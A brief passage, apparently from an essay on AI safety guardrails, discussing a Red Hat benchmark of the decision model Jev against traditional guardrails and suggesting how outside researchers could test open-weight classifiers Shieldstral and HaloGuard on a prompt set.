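*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares the commercial decision model Jev with Red Hat's own guardrails on accuracy, cost and delay. Red Hat, which sells software for running AI models, published the comparison in the same month as PolicyLM and CoPE-B-S1, and has an interest in one side of it. The comparison is about whether to adopt a new kind of product, not how large a guard needs to be.

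Outside researchers could quickly test Shieldstral against HaloGuard, since both are open-weight. At 100 milliseconds per prompt, each could classify all 7,232 of Artificial Analysis' prompts in about 12 minutes on one graphics card. Writing new prompts that neither company could have trained on would take much longer, but would make the result far more informative.
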